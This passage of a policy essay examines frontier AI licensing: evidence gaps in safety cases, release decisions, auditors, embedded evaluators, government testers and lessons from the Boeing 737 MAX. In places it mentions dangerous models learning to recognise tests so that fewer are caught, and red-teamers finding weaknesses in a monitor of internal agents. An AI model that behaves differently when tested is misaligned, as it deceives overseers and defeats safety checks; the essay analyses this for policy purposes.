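Ziosi and colleagues list open problems where they think the evidence falls short, and deliberately don't propose solutions. One problem is that better models of how harm happens are needed. They describe a method in which analysts choose typical attacks, break each into steps, and estimate how often people succeed at each step without AI. The analysts then use test results to estimate how much an AI model would help at each step, and combine the estimates. Researchers have done this for nine kinds of cyberattack. In the hospital model, this method would replace the invented figure of 10 per cent with an estimate that critics could examine step by step.

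Studies that Ziosi and colleagues cite suggest that outside testers miss risks when they see only a model's answers, and that they may need to examine its training data or internal workings. That access would give more people a chance to steal or leak the model, and testers may want to keep their own methods secret from the developer. Researchers have barely explored how to protect both the model and the testers' methods.

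Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the tests. Under the American executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside experts can catch errors.

Evidence from actual use could show whether the tests predict anything. Ziosi and colleagues want developers and researchers to link records of model use with reports of harm, and to compare both with the original risk analysis. Developers now share such data mostly by choice, and in different forms. A regulator could ask a developer to predict before release, for example, how many customers will get past the hacking filter in three months, and then compare the prediction with what happened. This would quickly reveal which developers are overconfident,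 but would be much less informative about pandemics and other disasters that are too rare to check predictions against.

Better evidence might still not make safety cases reliable. Engineers developed them for mature technologies whose failures they understood. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and that they can create a false sense of safety because they can't rule out unknown dangers. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to identify risks that nobody had yet recognised.

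### Is weak evidence a reason to refuse?

People draw opposite conclusions from these problems. Some think it is too early to require approval. They argue that if no test can show that a model is safe, a licence is only an official guess that gives the public false confidence. They also expect developers to learn to pass the tests without making their models safer, while applicants bear the cost of the delay.

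Others conclude that the gap is itself a reason to refuse. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a system that scores each planned use of an AI system on five measures, including risk and human control, and approves it only if every score reaches a minimum. If required evidence is missing, the system refuses the application or passes it to a human reviewer. Where lives are at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the minimum, so a score of 88 with an interval from 80 to 96 would fail a minimum of 85. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, as it is meant to under prior approval. But a confidence interval normally reflects only chance variation in the results, so it would not widen if the model had recognised the test or if the replica was unlike a real hospital.

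The release rule shows when each conclusion is right. Take the test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and the same test after half of the dangerous models have learned to recognise it, so that it catches only 40 per cent. With the benefit of a safe model again set at 10, the value per model is:

| | Dangerous model costs 990 | Dangerous model costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | −10 | 8.0 |
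| Release after passing the original test | 4.86 | 8.46 |
| Release after passing the weakened test | −3.06 | 7.74 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

When the harm from a dangerous model is set at 990, the weakened test is still better than no test, but passing it no longer justifies release, so the regulator should refuse. When the harm is set at 90, it is best to release models without the test, because the test now blocks too many safe models for the few dangerous ones it catches. The same weakness in the evidence therefore supports critics who call approval premature when harms are moderate, and supporters of refusal when harms are catastrophic.

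A regulator can also approve a narrower release, which requires the developer to prove less. The evidence for the hospital model doesn't support selling it to everyone, because the stalled runs undermine the inability argument and nobody knows how long the filters would hold against determined criminals. It may well support a three-month release to verified security teams on the developer's own servers, since few attackers could get access and the developer could switch the model off. It doesn't support publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. The developer would then have to prove that the model can't complete a break-in, and its own testers could not agree on whether it can.

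## Who should judge whether the risk is acceptable?

No candidate now has everything the job requires. Developers know their models best but profit from releasing them. Private auditors see only what developers agree to show them, and most government testers have no power to stop a release. Measuring a risk and accepting it on behalf of others also suit different people. Measuring it takes expertise, but accepting it is a political judgement because the people who might be harmed have not agreed to the risk.

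In the hospital example, the estimate of extra successful attacks ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 a year. Better tests could narrow that range, but someone would still have to decide whether patients should put up with one extra attack a year so that other hospitals can use the model to find flaws in their own networks.

### The developer

A developer has the training records, the test results and the engineers who built the model, and it can hold back a release without asking anyone. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, though no law forbade the release.

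Seven months earlier, Anthropic had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it no longer promises to pause when a competitor is close behind. There is a serious argument for this, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But Anthropic changed the policy by itself, and the people exposed to the risk had no say. OpenAI could likewise decide differently about its next model.

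Stelling and colleagues found that companies' published policies do little to make their decisions about acceptable risk predictable. They scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. Most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Still, a company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that much of the gap comes from choice rather than ignorance.

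A board of directors can overrule managers, but directors mainly serve the company, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not.

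That report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment, and the decision seems to have been close. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models. The review called the decision to raise the risk level "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, and criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. This was unusually candid, but outsiders learned of the disagreement only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

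### California's auditors

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws meant to build up a profession of AI auditors. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court may consider an audit, but a clean audit does not decide the case.

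According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a commission to write standards for these audits, including an advanced set that went beyond the legal minimum. The final law has no such commission. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and consider existing standards written by others.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell these audits. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or audit its own work, and nobody on the audit may negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but the final law lets them accept one as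 soon as it ends. The auditor must list in its report any gaps in the evidence it saw, but it has to give the report only to the company, so the public may never learn about those gaps.

Both laws let the audited company pay the auditor. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but the auditor can still hope that a lenient report will bring more work.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a 2013 paper, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings.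 The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. A legislature could adopt all of these measures for AI, though random assignment will make little difference until more than a few auditors are able to test a frontier model.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval.

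Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms Anthropic settled on. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Excluding the architecture could matter for safety, because a change to it might affect whether anyone can still read a model's reasoning. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

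Reviewers with this kind of access can find problems the company missed. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

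According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they may not, for example, own its shares or take its funding. METR's *Featured Research* confirms that METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it free use of their models. Other sources committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026.

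METR therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic to grant it access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that they can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish that opinion, subject to redactions, but Anthropic could still release the model.

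Every outsider with deep access is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

### The auditors in the White House accord

The six signatories of the White House accord also promised to use outside auditors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That is narrower than asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor could truthfully report that every filter on the hospital model works as its developer intended, even if the filters were not designed to reduce the risk enough.

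The accord names no auditor and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no single testing method. The companies will meet to write standards themselves. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to the accord, however, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

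### Government testers

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | About $10 million a year | By agreement | None |
| National Security Agency (US) | Classified | By agreement, under the June executive order | None under the order |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work on AI | Can demand it | Yes, through a Commission emergency order |

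CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. METR's donors promised seven times CAISI's yearly budget in six months. In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

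Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry as a result. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening because the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

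The centre has access to models only with their developers' consent. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the first agreements, from August 2024, which gave the centre's predecessor access to major new models before and after release but no power to delay a release.

The NSA knows far more about hacking than a small civilian office could. But it is also an intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks, so it could use a model that is good at finding security flaws. It might want such a model kept from the public but available to spies, or it might play down a danger to protect a useful tool. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the agency is so secretive that there probably wouldn't be any even if it had. The public also can't check the agency's reasoning, as the earlier dispute over its classified test showed.

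The UK AI Security Institute is the best funded of the specialist testing bodies whose budgets are public, and it helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It could supply good measurements to almost any government. But it answers to British ministers, who have no authority to accept a risk for people in Ohio or Manila. It is also part of a department that tries to attract AI companies to Britain.

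Of the four, only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal force behind it. Its capacity is limited, which is why the lead drafters of the EU's code of practice wanted it to have 200 staff.

More money would help all of these bodies except perhaps the NSA, but some of the methods they need don't exist yet. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

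### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegation

A regulator without enough experts can ask the applicant's own employees to do some of the checking. American law lets the FAA do this, and many of the people who approved design decisions on the 737 MAX for the agency were Boeing engineers. Boeing chose them and paid their salaries. A House committee that investigated the plane's crashes reported that 39 per cent of those who replied to an internal survey in 2016 perceived potential "undue pressure".

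The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change and kept working from a description of the weaker version. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

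After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA did measure the risk. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to a failure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came in March 2019. Because the FAA already had a usable estimate, this later failure was mostly in accepting the risk. Neither passengers nor foreign regulators had seen that estimate.

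An AI regulator would face the same temptation to delegate and would have better reason to, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. The change to MCAS also resembles the hospital model's October update, which let the model work on one task for several days. A regulator that approved the model in September because its runs had stalled would be relying on an outdated description unless somebody told it about the new feature.

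After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it, and to review the main safety assumptions about critical systems itself before delegating the rest. An AI law could similarly let the developer run most of the tests while officials choose the most important claims and check those themselves.

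### Congress, a new regulator or an international agency

When the government wants to deploy a dangerous system itself, a regulator inside the executive branch has a conflict of interest much like the developer's. One proposal would therefore require Congress to approve the government's own high-risk AI deployments, such as a system that chooses military targets. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot keep a veto that bypasses the president, but it can prohibit a class of deployments by statute and then pass a new law for each exception. Deployments in that class would then be prohibited by default, as under prior approval, and voters could see who had voted to accept the risk.

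Approval by legislators might work for a few major decisions a year, but it would be a poor way to approve commercial models. Most legislators could not evaluate the test results, and a company with good lobbyists might have a better chance of approval than one with a safe model. Legislators are better placed to decide in advance how much of each kind of risk is acceptable.

For individual models, several proposals would create a licensing agency. In 2023 Senate testimony that the AI Now Institute quotes, Sam Altman asked for one, along with audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that such an agency could turn into "check-box certification" or come under the industry's influence.

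In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the advocacy group ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. The paper proposes separate licences for training a model with more than 10^25 operations, running very large data centres, and building applications on a licensed model. Approval for an application would be automatic if it added no significant capability. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown, and a separate scientific group would advise the board on capabilities and risks.

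The proposal thus separates the advisers from the people who decide, but it doesn't specify who would appoint the board or how the public could remove it. It also settles some of the hardest political questions itself, by banning superintelligence and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Frontier developers already use their models to improve other AI systems.

An international agency could address the risk that a model released in one country does harm in any other. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check whether countries have diverted nuclear material, and a board of 35 member states decides how to respond and can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Licensing power plants remains a national task. An AI equivalent could plausibly verify test results or count advanced chips. Governments are unlikely to let it license their most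 valuable software, since they refuse to give the IAEA that power over reactors.

### Why separate measuring a risk from accepting it

The simplest reason to leave this judgment to political institutions is legitimacy. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The court held that political institutions must decide what level of risk is unacceptable, because scientific experts have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. The institutions still had to take the science seriously and explain why they departed from it.

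Separating risk estimation from the release decision can also protect the estimates. People who do both may bias the estimate towards the decision they prefer. A team that wants to approve the hospital model could report 0.4 extra attacks a year and omit the higher estimate of 3.6. If somebody else decides, the team has less reason to hide the range, and the decider cannot present a preference as a scientific finding. Experts who only measure the risk are also easier to protect from blame, so they may be more willing to report bad news.

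Assessing a risk cannot be fully separated from deciding whether it is acceptable, because whoever designs the tests has to make value judgments about which harms to count and how cautiously to treat missing evidence. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended that agencies keep the assessment of a risk distinct from the decision about it, but advised against putting the two in separate organisations, because assessors who are cut off from decision-makers may answer the wrong questions. The EU did separate them for food, with mixed results. Its food safety authority assesses genetically modified crops, but national governments have repeatedly deadlocked on whether to approve them, which leaves the decision to the Commission.

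In a workable version for frontier models, the legislature would set a limit for each kind of harm, such as no more than one extra hospital attack a year. Public experts would estimate each model's risk and publish the range as well as the central figure. The regulator could approve a model clearly within the limit. For any other model, a minister or agency head would have to sign a public decision admitting that the risk might exceed the limit and explaining why the benefits justify it, much as a European government must when it approves a project that harms a protected habitat. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret because it would help attackers, but a court or legislative committee could read it so that the official would not be the only judge of the decision.
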